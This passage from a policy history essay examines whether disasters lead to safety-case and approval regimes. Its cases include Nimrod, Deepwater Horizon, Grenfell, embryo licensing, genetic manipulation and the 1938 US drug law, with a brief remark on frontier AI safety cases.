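The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to review what had gone wrong. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the review had no statutory powers and sat in Ministry of Defence premises, but it clearly showed its independence by naming the people it blamed. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* traced the fire to three design changes. Engineers fitted the hot duct in about 1969, connected more equipment to it in about 1979, and added permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The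 fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling.

Military regulations had required safety cases for aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it. The defence research company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000.

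BAE's engineers labelled the danger from the hot duct H73 but never assessed it properly. When the company handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was among them. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team, which had not read the reports carefully, then worked through the remaining hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

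There had also been a near miss in November 2004, when the same kind of duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the people involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have saved XV230. Such claims are usually hard to judge, but this one is fairly convincing because BAE had already listed the hazard and someone only had to assess it properly. At Flixborough, by contrast, a safety case written the year before would not have mentioned the bypass pipe.

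The Nimrod accident is weaker evidence against approval regimes because the Ministry of Defence did not have to convince an outside regulator. The ministry paid for the safety case, operated the aircraft and decided for itself that the document was good enough.

### Haddon-Cave's "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave also listed twelve faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Most seriously, they set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". Very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the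 Nimrods were based, had known that their aircraft had a safety case.

Lord Cullen had heard much the same at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. One senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case was any good.

Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to keep the method, which he called invaluable when people used it properly. He recommended that the armed forces write the documents themselves, with a major role for the crews and mechanics who knew the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short document for its whole life, owned by a regulator and backed by a single register of risks. He wanted to call it a "risk case", because the name "safety case" assumes the conclusion. He defined it as "reasonable confirmation that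 risks are managed to ALARP", a more modest claim than that the aircraft is safe.

The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009). In April 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates all military flying and is independent of the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. The authority's powers come from a charter signed by the defence secretary, not from an Act of Parliament.

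Ministers changed some of the recommendations on safety cases. They rejected the proposed new name because they thought it would cause confusion. They gave ownership of each safety case to the commanders responsible for flying the aircraft, not to the regulator, and manufacturers continued to supply the first version.

The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* reviewed the changes in 2012. It found that crews and mechanics were increasingly involved, but that the new authority had never been fully staffed. The panel had not examined in detail whether the safety cases had become shorter, so its review cannot show whether the ministry had fixed the fault Haddon-Cave complained about most. In 2024 the ministry's guidance still defined a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe.

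### Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010

Six months after Haddon-Cave reported, gas surged up a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP. Eleven people died, and oil poured into the sea for nearly three months.

The American regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had the same conflict of interest as Britain's had before Piper Alpha. It promoted energy development, regulated drilling and collected the government's revenue from it. Within a month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the interior secretary ordered the agency split into three bodies, as Paterson describes. Britain had kept safety and licensing together for twenty years, through the Burgoyne review and up to 1991.

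Changing the type of regulation was more contentious. American rules were detailed and prescriptive, much like the British ones Cullen had wanted to replace. Several observers, including the national commission that investigated the spill, suggested looking at the British approach.

The US government kept its detailed rules and added to them, but did not adopt a safety case regime. In October 2010 it published a rule requiring offshore operators to run a safety and environmental management system, which had been voluntary, and gave them until November 2011 to comply. Operators had to analyse their hazards, train their staff and have the system audited. Later rules tightened the requirements for wells and for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that should seal a well in an emergency. Companies already needed a permit for each well, which was a kind of approval regime, but they did not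 have to convince the regulator before starting work that the whole operation was safe enough.

Some of the opposition came from distrust of the oil companies. The American law professor Rena Steinzor argued that BP's familiarity with safety cases in the North Sea might have contributed to the attitude to risk behind the disaster. If she was right, leaving the details to operators would give a careless company more freedom. Her argument is hard to prove, since BP was following American rules in the Gulf.

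Paterson thought the British system was basically sound, and that no regulator could write detailed rules fast enough for an industry that knew more than the regulator did. But he advised the United States to borrow selected ideas rather than copy the whole regime. Requiring management systems without having the regulator accept them roughly fits that advice. Cost and staffing were probably obstacles too. HSE had needed many more staff to run its offshore regime, and the Gulf had far more platforms than the North Sea.

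The European Union legislated, although the accident had happened in American waters. The British government quickly reviewed its own rules after the spill and pronounced them "fit for purpose", but when the European Parliament called for action in October 2010, it named only one member state, Britain, and criticised its injury figures. Directive 2013/30/EU nonetheless followed the British model by requiring each operator to submit a report on major hazards, in effect a safety case, and to have it accepted before operating. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) credits the directive with introducing the safety case throughout offshore Europe. Britain implemented the directive through its 2015 regulations, which added major environmental damage to the accidents an operator had to consider.

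Deepwater Horizon is therefore good evidence that a disaster is not enough to bring about a safety case regime. The explosion had all of Birkland's features, it dominated the news for months, and a tested proposal was available, yet more than ten years later the United States had no such regime offshore. Europe adopted one within about three years, even though the accident had not happened there. Its decision was easier because Britain, which had a large share of the Union's offshore industry, had been running a safety case regime for two decades.

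### Thousand-page safety cases

By then British operators were also complaining about paperwork. Resubmitting every safety case every three years seemed to achieve less each time, so in 2005 HSE replaced the resubmissions with a thorough review every five years. HSE also required operators to describe how they had consulted their workers, and encouraged managers to do risk assessments they had been leaving to consultants.

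The documents still kept growing. Thompson and Taylor, themselves consultants, describe offshore safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages. Between 1992 and 2015 the number of regulations rose from 17 to 41, and they questioned whether the additions had reduced the risk to workers. Each safety case had to contain everything a reader needed to judge it, and HSE's specialists in electrics, corrosion, wells and many other subjects all wanted detail. Operators also had to cover room temperatures, lavatories and washbasins.

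Haddon-Cave blamed consultants for padding military safety cases, but much of the length of offshore safety cases came from what the regulator asked for, so writing them in-house would not have made them much shorter. Thompson and Taylor wanted to keep the regime, but suggested producing a "light" version of the safety case for the workforce and referring to the company's databases instead of copying details from them.

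The most worrying evidence came from HSE's own inspections of maintenance on about 100 offshore installations between 2004 and 2007. All of them needed an accepted safety case to operate. Paterson reports that the quality of maintenance varied widely, sometimes between platforms run by the same company. Some operators struggled to track which equipment was faulty or overdue for attention. The main structures and the equipment that contained the oil and gas were in reasonable condition, but other pipes and valves were deteriorating. HSE also doubted that senior managers understood the risks of postponing repairs to safety equipment.

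A safety case is supposed to reflect the platform's current condition, and on many platforms it evidently did not. HSE found the problem by sending inspectors to look, much as somebody would have had to visit a relay room at Clapham to find the fault there. Paterson concludes that a safety case regime needs the regulator as much as a prescriptive regime does, mainly to look for risks that operators overlook.

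It is harder to say whether the offshore regime has prevented another Piper Alpha. When Paterson wrote in 2011, no disaster had tested it. Nancy Leveson, an American engineering professor, had by then criticised safety cases in general. Wilkinson replied in *Review of Leveson Paper* that her paper relied too heavily on Nimrod and that North Sea data did not support her. The point about Nimrod is fair, since it was one badly run case inside one ministry. The North Sea record is encouraging, but disasters on that scale are so rare that two decades without one prove little, and platforms were also changing for other reasons.

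Paper safety has also become an issue for frontier AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases that rest mainly on tests of a finished model. They point out that aircraft makers base their case for an engine's safety on a long series of design decisions, each made to reduce a known danger, and not only on test flights that did not crash. An AI developer that writes its safety case only when it is ready to release a model may simply confirm a decision it has already made. Something close to this happened with the Nimrod, whose safety case was written by people who assumed the aircraft was safe.

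### Lakanal House, 3 July 2009

Nearly four months before the Nimrod review came out, a fire at Lakanal House, a council tower block in south London, killed six people, three of them children. The fire spread partly through exterior panels that the council had fitted during a refurbishment. The inquest jury found that residents could have escaped along communal balconies to the main stairway, according to the BBC's *Lakanal House*. The jury also found that the fire brigade should have told one mother to leave with her children once it was clear how much smoke was in her flat.

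There was no public inquiry into the Lakanal House fire. The inquest ended in March 2013, nearly four years after the fire. The coroner then wrote to Eric Pickles, the communities secretary, with recommendations for preventing more deaths (Kirkham, 2013, *Lakanal House fire 3 July 2009*). The law required Pickles to reply within 56 days but did not require him to follow the recommendations.

Pickles (2013) replied in 53 days. One of the coroner's main requests was to review Approved Document B, the official guide to the building regulations on fire safety, and make it easier to understand. Pickles agreed to publish a new version, but the government had not published it when Grenfell Tower burned four years later. The coroner also wanted owners of tall blocks to keep information about the building on site for firefighters. According to Inside Housing's *Recommendation rejected by Pickles as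 ‘disproportionate’ in 2013*, Pickles rejected this as "unnecessary and disproportionate", and the Grenfell inquiry later recommended it again.

Pickles told the Grenfell inquiry that he had treated the coroner's recommendations with "some scepticism" because officials had told him the inquest heard confused evidence. According to Inside Housing's *Former minister admits scepticism over Lakanal recommendations*, he also felt that changing the building regulations "wasn't immediately urgent". The journalist Peter Apps called the failure to act on Approved Document B a missed opportunity.

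There were other reasons why the law did not change. Local Government Lawyer's *Coroner in tower block fire inquest urges action by council and DCLG* reports that the jury criticised Southwark council and the fire brigade. That criticism made it easier to treat the fire as a local failure. The coroner had also not asked for an approval regime or a new regulator, so ministers could have accepted every recommendation without creating either.

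The government's general opposition to regulation was more important, and is clearest in its treatment of fire risk assessors. Owners of blocks of flats had to have the fire risks assessed, but anyone could sell assessments, even without training. Officials knew by March 2009, before the Lakanal fire, that some enforcing authorities and some people responsible for buildings were worried about the competence of some assessors. Several industry bodies asked for compulsory certification. In 2010 an official told the fire minister that businesses were unlikely to welcome more regulation, though the official had no evidence for this, and the department stuck to voluntary guidance.

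The department held the same position after the inquest. In April 2013 an industry federation proposed a "passport" that would record each assessor's competence. One official called the idea "control freakery", and by October the federation had dropped it, citing the government's opposition to regulation and its spending cuts among the reasons. That July, the minister Brandon Lewis was also reluctant to pursue a national fire safety regulator.

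In Kingdon's terms, specialists had recognised the problem and had proposals ready, but the political will was missing. The Lakanal House fire is evidence against the idea that a disaster is enough to bring about reform, though weaker evidence than Deepwater Horizon. The fire was sudden, deadly and widely reported, but it killed six people, and a minister could delay acting more easily than after a disaster with more deaths.

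### Grenfell Tower, 14 June 2017

Eight years after Lakanal House, a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London. It spread through the window to the new cladding, whose panels had a flammable plastic core, and climbed to the roof in about half an hour. The fire killed 72 people. In its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), the UK government apologised on behalf of the British state for failing to keep the residents safe.

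Hundreds of other tall buildings soon turned out to have similar cladding, so ministers could not treat the fire as one council's failure. They set up a public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Martin Moore-Bick. They asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired HSE until the previous year, to review the building regulations and fire safety.

Hackitt's appointment mattered in much the same way as Cullen's inquiry had after Piper Alpha. In her final report, in May 2018, she argued that the rules were confusing and poorly enforced, and that nobody was clearly responsible for a building's safety over its lifetime. She proposed safety cases for tall residential buildings, a regulator involving HSE, and a series of approvals before anyone could move in. HSE had been reading safety cases for decades, so she was proposing to extend a method it already knew.

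Ministers banned combustible cladding on new tall residential buildings later in 2018, although Hackitt had not recommended a simple ban. As with the pipeline valves after Piper Alpha, a narrow rule about the most obvious cause came years before the broader regime.

The Building Safety Act, which created the new regime, became law in April 2022, less than five years after the fire. As after Ladbroke Grove, ministers did not wait for the inquiry's final report, which Moore-Bick published more than two years later, in September 2024.

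Parliament would very probably not have passed this Act in 2022 without the fire, which killed 72 people. The government had resisted even compulsory certificates for fire risk assessors, so it was unlikely to have been planning a safety case regime for blocks of flats. But the form of the law came largely from Hackitt's review, and a different reviewer might well have asked for clearer rules and more inspectors.

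### Safety case reports and the three gateways

The Act applies to residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. It has different rules for occupied buildings and planned ones.

For an occupied tower, the owner or manager responsible must assess two dangers, the spread of fire and structural failure, and take all reasonable steps to control them. A safety case report sets out the assessment and those steps. Whoever writes the report on a 1960s block, for example, would have to find out, often without the original drawings, what the outside walls are made of, whether the fire doors still close and how residents would get out. They would then have to explain why the precautions are enough.

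The Building Safety Regulator, which the Act placed inside HSE, began calling in these buildings for assessment in April 2024 and expected to finish them all in about five years. It issues a certificate if it is satisfied, but residents can go on living in a building without one, so the report resembles those from chemical works more than an offshore safety case. Making residents wait for a certificate would be impractical, because thousands of tower blocks would have to be emptied, whereas the owner of an oil platform can stop production while the regulator decides.

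New buildings face stricter control at three "gateways". The developer must address fire safety when applying for planning permission, then get the regulator's approval before construction starts and again before anyone moves in. The second and third gateways are a true approval regime. Builders needed approval under the old system too, but for many projects they could choose a private inspector, who depended on them for business. Railtrack similarly depended on the train companies whose safety cases it judged. At Grenfell Tower, though, the council's own building control department had approved the refurbishment.

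The second gateway soon became a bottleneck. The regulator was supposed to decide on a new tower within 12 weeks, but in 2025 decisions commonly took more than 30. Developers complained of slow and inconsistent assessments, while the regulator said many applications did not show how the building would meet the regulations. Both could be true, since the regulator was short of specialists and the industry was not used to proving its designs safe before starting work. Repairs to existing towers also needed approval, so the queue delayed the removal of dangerous cladding.

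In June 2025 the government announced new leadership and a faster process, and in January 2026 it moved the regulator out of HSE into a separate body but kept the gateways. The delays show that the regulator could stop construction, but not whether the towers it eventually approved were safer. Fires as deadly as Grenfell are so rare that it may take decades to get evidence from accident figures.

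Much of the wider reform was also unfinished. The UK government was still considering which buildings should count as higher-risk when it published its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* in February 2026. Its *Progress report May 2026* warned that dates for carrying out the inquiry's recommendations might change, because many depended on consultation and parliamentary time. The February report also covered a fundamental review of the guidance to the building regulations, including Approved Document B, which the Lakanal House coroner had asked ministers in 2013 to make clearer.

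## Whether approval regimes ever come without a disaster

Most of the disasters people cite to explain British safety law are ones that changed it. People trace the offshore rules back to Piper Alpha, but few consider the Alexander Kielland, a floating accommodation rig whose loss killed 24 Britons in 1980, because it led to no British law. Choosing cases this way makes disasters seem more likely to change the law than they are.

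The four famous accidents therefore can't show that a disaster is sufficient to produce an approval regime. Whether a disaster is necessary is easier to test, because a single regime that arose without one would show that it isn't, no matter how that example was found.

The railway safety case regulations of 1994 may be an example of an approval regime that came without a disaster, though someone could still attribute them to the Clapham crash five years earlier. Britain also introduced controls on genetic manipulation and embryo research, and neither field had had a comparable disaster.

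### Genetic manipulation, 1973 to 1992

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it inside bacteria. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that biochemists, who were doing most of this work, had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

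After discussions at two scientific meetings in 1973, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. Some researchers resented the interference, but Britain's Medical Research Council told its staff to observe the moratorium, and a review was under way within a month. In a report the government published in January 1975, a working party under the botanist Lord Ashby concluded that the techniques promised great benefits and that the work should continue with precautions.

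The conference met the next month at Asilomar, in California, and adopted the principles that scientists should design containment into each experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Work with a harmless gene might need only good laboratory practice, while work with genes from a tumour virus might need a sealed laboratory and bacteria too weakened to survive outside it.

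In August 1975 ministers asked Sir Robert Williams, who ran the Public Health Laboratory Service, to draft a code of practice for British laboratories (Hansard, 1975). A year later his report was at the printers (Hansard, 1976). That November the education secretary named the first chairman of a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which would examine laboratories' proposals, assess the hazards and advise on precautions. She told MPs that regulations would have to wait until the Health and Safety Commission finished consulting (Hansard, 1976). *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* records that a European Science Foundation committee recommended the Williams report for use across Europe.

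The regulations took effect in August 1978. They required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify HSE and the advisory group first, but not to get their approval. Like the 1982 rules for chemical sites, they had the weakest of the four degrees of legal force. Stewart's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering* reports a later HSE proposal to change the rules so that scientists had to seek permission. In practice, control was tighter than the law required, because the research councils expected the scientists they funded to follow the group's advice.

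Consent became a legal requirement in the early 1990s. *Envisioning grassroots science* describes how the advisory arrangements became more formal under the Environmental Protection Act 1990. The Act prohibited releasing certain genetically modified organisms without the minister's consent, and regulations made in 1992 required HSE's consent for riskier laboratory work. Both followed European directives. There had still been no disaster. Officials had relaxed many of the laboratory controls around 1980, after years of experiments without visible harm, so scientists were less worried when the approval regime arrived than they had been in 1974.

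The scientists' warning had some of the effect that a disaster usually has. It came from the people best placed to judge the danger, and the moratorium gave them a reason to want rules, since they could not resume the experiments until rules were agreed. Public alarm played little part. Dixon (1975), in *Tailored genes*, called the media's reaction to the Ashby report "remarkably restrained" and counted one sensational headline about a "super-bug". Ministers could also make the regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act, without a new Bill.

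Governments without such a power found it harder to legislate. The American guidelines of 1976 bound only researchers with federal funding, and Congress considered several bills over the next two years but passed none. In West Germany the research minister began seeking a law in 1978 but failed in 1980, after what *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes as fierce resistance from the Max Planck Society and the German Research Foundation. In 1989 a court ruled that the chemical company Hoechst could not run a plant making insulin with modified bacteria unless parliament passed a law on the subject, and West Germany legislated in 1990.

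Berg's letter led to Ashby's report and then to Williams's, although an earlier accident probably made ministers readier to regulate laboratories. In 1973 smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people. The government later set up a working party on dangerous pathogens, and Williams's terms of reference required him to consider applying the group's controls to genetic manipulation. But smallpox was a known deadly disease that a laboratory had failed to contain, whereas Berg's letter was about organisms that did not yet exist. The outbreak is an even less likely reason for the consent rules made nearly twenty years later to carry out a European directive.

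### Embryo research and fertility treatment, 1978 to 1990

On 25 July 1978, a week before the genetic manipulation regulations took effect, Lesley Brown gave birth in Oldham to a healthy girl, Louise, the first baby conceived outside the body. The physiologist Robert Edwards, the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe and the nurse Jean Purdy had fertilised an egg in a dish and placed the embryo in Brown's womb. No law specifically covered this procedure, or what anyone might do with an embryo they did not place in a womb.

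The government waited four years before asking a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to study the subject. The central recommendation of the Warnock report, published in July 1984, was a statutory authority to license embryo research and certain fertility treatments. Unlicensed research would be a crime, and nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. Everybody could also understand a fixed number of days, and an inspector could check it.

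Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for it. But Warnock thought that most people, whatever their views, wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed".

Ministers were in no hurry to legislate, but Enoch Powell introduced a Bill to ban embryo research, and in February 1985 MPs supported it by 238 votes to 66. The Bill ran out of parliamentary time, but scientists had seen that Parliament might stop their work. Soon afterwards the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It had no legal powers, but it inspected clinics and approved research projects, so Parliament had a working model to copy when it came to consider a statutory authority. Scientists, patients and sympathetic MPs also formed a campaign group, Progress,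 to defend research.

In November 1987 the government published plans with two alternative clauses on embryo research, one banning it and the other allowing it under licence. MPs would have a free vote. The Commons chose licensing in April 1990 by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and the new authority began issuing licences the following August. The Act makes it an offence to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The authority can refuse licences, attach conditions to them or revoke them, so its control is as strong as the control over nuclear sites.

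Here the threat of a ban created support for regulation, as disasters had elsewhere. Researchers might ordinarily have resisted a licensing law as a burden, but after the vote on Powell's Bill it was their best hope of continuing their work, because MPs who disliked the idea of unlimited experiments could vote for limited ones.

### Whether the embryo law was about safety

Parliament's motive was largely moral. MPs argued over what an embryo is and what people owe to it, and the fourteen-day limit protects no patient or neighbour from injury. Sceptics may therefore say that the Act has little to do with dangerous industries.

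The Act's coverage also suggests that protecting patients was not its main purpose. Doctors needed a licence to fertilise an egg in a dish. They didn't need one for a related treatment called GIFT if they used the woman's own eggs and her partner's sperm. In GIFT, doctors placed the eggs and sperm in the woman's fallopian tube, so that fertilisation happened inside her body. Yet GIFT could cause the same risky multiple pregnancies as fertilisation in a dish.

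Safety did have some influence. The voluntary authority limited how many embryos a doctor could put back, because triplets and quadruplets are often born dangerously early, and the statutory authority kept a limit. But safety concerns alone would probably have led only to professional guidance, which was how Britain dealt with most new medical procedures.

The Act still disproves the claim that governments never adopt an approval regime without a disaster, because that claim covers regimes adopted for any reason. It does not disprove the narrower claim that governments never adopt one *to prevent accidents* without a disaster. The consent rules for genetic manipulation disprove that claim too, as do the railway regulations of 1994 if Clapham did not cause them.

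Louise Brown's birth could count as a focusing event. It was sudden and unprecedented, everybody learned of it at once, and people who feared experiments on embryos thought it might lead to harm. But it was not a disaster, and if it opened a policy window, the government did not use it, since the Act came twelve years later.

### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and the drug law of 1938

The American drug law of 1938 shows how a disaster can have two different effects on one statute. Carpenter and Sin (2007) study that law in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, drawing on the records of regulators, congressional committees and the American Medical Association. They describe a "tragedy narrative" of regulation, in which a dramatic event reveals the dangers of an unregulated market, the public protests and politicians respond. They point out that the events in such narratives range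 from accidents, such as the gas leak at Bhopal, to pieces of writing, such as Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*. The category is so broad that a historian can find a tragedy behind almost any law.

*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* is the fullest contemporary account. Its author, Cavers, was a law professor who helped draft the original bill and admitted to being a biased judge. Senator Royal Copeland introduced that bill in June 1933. Over the next five years Congress considered five main versions, while drug makers, advertisers, publishers and apple growers worked to weaken them. Cavers thought there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass. But no version before the end of 1937 would have required a company to get approval before selling a new drug. The drafters kept the existing system, in which officials looked for violations after a product was on sale. Cavers thought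 a more ambitious bill would have been politically impractical, and doubted that anyone yet knew how to run a comprehensive licensing scheme.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug, as a liquid. The company's pharmacist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and had checked the result only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. An animal test or a look at the published research would have revealed the danger. Cavers puts the deaths at between 73 and just over 90. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) gives 105.

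The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked down nearly all of the 240 gallons the company distributed. The agency's only legal ground was that the label was false, because an "elixir" has to contain alcohol and this one didn't.

Cavers believed the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs, which the Senate passed without debate in May 1938. The House put a similar provision into the main bill, and President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June.

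Ballent (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article in the FDA's magazine, writes that the deaths hastened an Act that had stalled after most of the arguments were over. Cavers calls them "directly responsible" for the provision on new drugs. Both seem to be right, because they describe different parts of the statute. The deaths sped up a general law that was already coming and led to an approval clause that would not otherwise have been in it.

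The clause was weaker than the British rule for oil platforms. A company had to submit evidence that its drug was safe, but could start selling it after a waiting period unless officials objected. Congress did not require officials to approve a drug before sale until 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) also credits advances in pharmacology and statistics, which combined with crises to produce review before sale. Congress could hardly have made companies prove safety before scientists knew how to test for it.

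Public outcry played a smaller part than the tragedy narrative suggests. Newspapers reported the deaths, but Cavers writes that the general public knew little or nothing about the bill. The *New York Times* apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Officials and a few legislators seem to have understood what the deaths implied, and they already had a bill to which they could add the remedy.

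### Studies that start with disasters

Researchers can partly avoid the selection problem by choosing the disasters first and then looking for what followed. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland studied American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured each event's size, such as deaths and property damage, and its scope, meaning how many people it could reasonably affect. He then checked whether official attention rose over the following two years.

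Oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes led to different politics. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and the highly visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The Three Mile Island accident, a partial reactor meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. An organised community of scientists and engineers was ready to press for better preparation after each earthquake, but there was no comparable lobby for hurricanes.

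Birkland has since criticised this work for measuring how much attention an event drew but ignoring what people said about it. He now stresses that a disaster does not guarantee any change. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that experience has to accumulate over several events. They also give the example of American school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom change the law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

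The British record only partly supports the idea that approval regimes result from an accumulation of accidents. Lakanal House came before Grenfell, and Southall before Ladbroke Grove. But if the Sea Gem accident helped to bring about offshore safety cases, it did so only after more than twenty years and a much worse disaster, Piper Alpha.

*Policy Shock*, a collection of studies published in 2017, compares how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Balleisen (2014), one of its editors, explained while the work was in progress that specialists were writing separate case studies, for instance on how American, French, German and Japanese regulators responded to nuclear accidents, so that readers could compare reactions to the same kind of shock. Some governments made cosmetic changes to hide their inaction, while others reorganised their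 agencies, demanded more transparency or tightened standards. This is good evidence that disasters don't reliably lead to any particular kind of law, though case studies can't show how likely each response is.

In *Recalibrating risk*, the book's concluding chapter, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) note how often people observe that crises spur regulation, and cite a large literature on the subject. But their study and Birkland's both start with crises, so neither could find a regime that came without one, such as embryo licensing. This way of choosing cases may be one reason the link between disasters and regulation looks so strong.

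### Sorting the cases

The first table sorts the cases by whether there was a disaster and whether an approval regime followed within ten years. A regime goes in the bottom row if lawmakers were mainly responding to something other than a disaster, even if the same industry had recently had an accident.

| | Approval regime | No new approval regime |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 (US); Windscale, 1957 (doubtful); Sea Gem, 1965 (structure and equipment only); Piper Alpha, 1988; Exxon Valdez, 1989 (US, spill response plans); Ladbroke Grove, 1999 (existing regime strengthened); Deepwater Horizon, 2010 (EU); Grenfell Tower, 2017 (new buildings) | Hartley Colliery, 1862; Flixborough, 1974; Seveso, 1976; Ekofisk Bravo, 1977; Alexander Kielland, 1980; Bhopal, 1984; Sandoz, 1986; King's Cross, 1987; Clapham, 1988; Southall, 1997; Hatfield, 2000; Potters Bar, 2002; Nimrod,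 2006; Lakanal House, 2009; Deepwater Horizon, 2010 (US) |
| **No disaster** | Embryo research and fertility treatment, 1990; genetic manipulation, early 1990s; railway safety cases, 1994; railway safety certificates, 2006 | Chemical works before 1974; genetic manipulation in Britain, 1978 (notification only); genetic engineering bill in West Germany, 1980 |

Several of these placements are debatable. Windscale could move to the bottom row, since the fire was probably not the main reason for the Act. The Sea Gem is in the top left because regulations under the 1971 Act required offshore installations to have a certificate of fitness. Southall, Hatfield and Potters Bar are weak evidence of inaction, because the railways already had an approval regime when those accidents happened. The accidents abroad are also weak evidence, because British ministers could more easily treat them as other countries'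 problems. The Nimrod accident led to a new military regulator, but under a ministerial charter.

These cases are not a random sample, so the number in each box doesn't give the chance that a disaster will lead to an approval regime. Forgotten small accidents would add to the top right box. The bottom right box could grow without limit, since it should include every activity that has had neither a disaster nor a licensing law.

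The second table gives the time from each disaster to the main law that followed it, counting to the date the law was made unless the table says otherwise.

| Disaster | Law | Time taken | Approval regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | US drug Act, June 1938 | Under 1 year | Yes |
| Windscale, October 1957 | Nuclear licensing Act, 1959 | Under 2 years | Yes, but Windscale exempt |
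| Sea Gem, December 1965 | Offshore installations Act, 1971 | About 5½ years | Narrow |
| Flixborough, June 1974 | Safety report regulations, December 1984 | 10½ years | No |
| Seveso, July 1976 | European directive, June 1982 | About 6 years | No |
| Piper Alpha, July 1988 | Offshore safety case regulations, November 1992 | 4 years 4 months | Yes |
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 1 year 5 months | Yes, for spill plans |
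| Ladbroke Grove, October 1999 | Railway safety case regulations, in force December 2000 | Under 15 months | Strengthened |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | US management system rule, October 2010 | 6 months | No |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | European offshore directive, 2013 | About 3 years | Yes |
| Grenfell Tower, June 2017 | Building Safety Act, April 2022 | 4 years 10 months | Yes |

Most of the quick laws built on a draft or a system that already existed. Congress had been working on the drug bill for four years when the elixir went on sale, and it had been arguing about oil spills for fourteen years. HSE was already accepting Railtrack's safety cases. After Flixborough, officials did not have a list of the dangerous sites. The number of deaths does not explain why some laws took longer than others. Flixborough killed almost as many people as Ladbroke Grove, yet the law took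 more than eight times as long.

Regimes introduced without a disaster were not always slow. The railway regulations took effect nineteen months after the government published its privatisation plans, sooner than any of the new safety case regimes that followed a disaster. A government with its own deadline can evidently legislate as fast as one responding to deaths. Others took longer. Embryo licensing came six years after the Warnock report, and consent rules for genetic manipulation came some eighteen years after Berg's letter.

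### Which of the three claims survives

Approval regimes can arise without a disaster, as embryo licensing did, and the rules on genetic manipulation show that this is also true of safety regimes. A disaster does not always lead to an approval regime, either. The clearest evidence is that Britain responded to Flixborough, and the United States to Deepwater Horizon, with a weaker kind of law.

The claim about speed is partly right. Disasters often bring a law forward, as the elixir deaths did with the general drug Act and as Windscale probably did with nuclear licensing. But sometimes they do more than that. Without the deaths, the approval clause for American drugs and the safety cases for North Sea platforms might not have come for a very long time.

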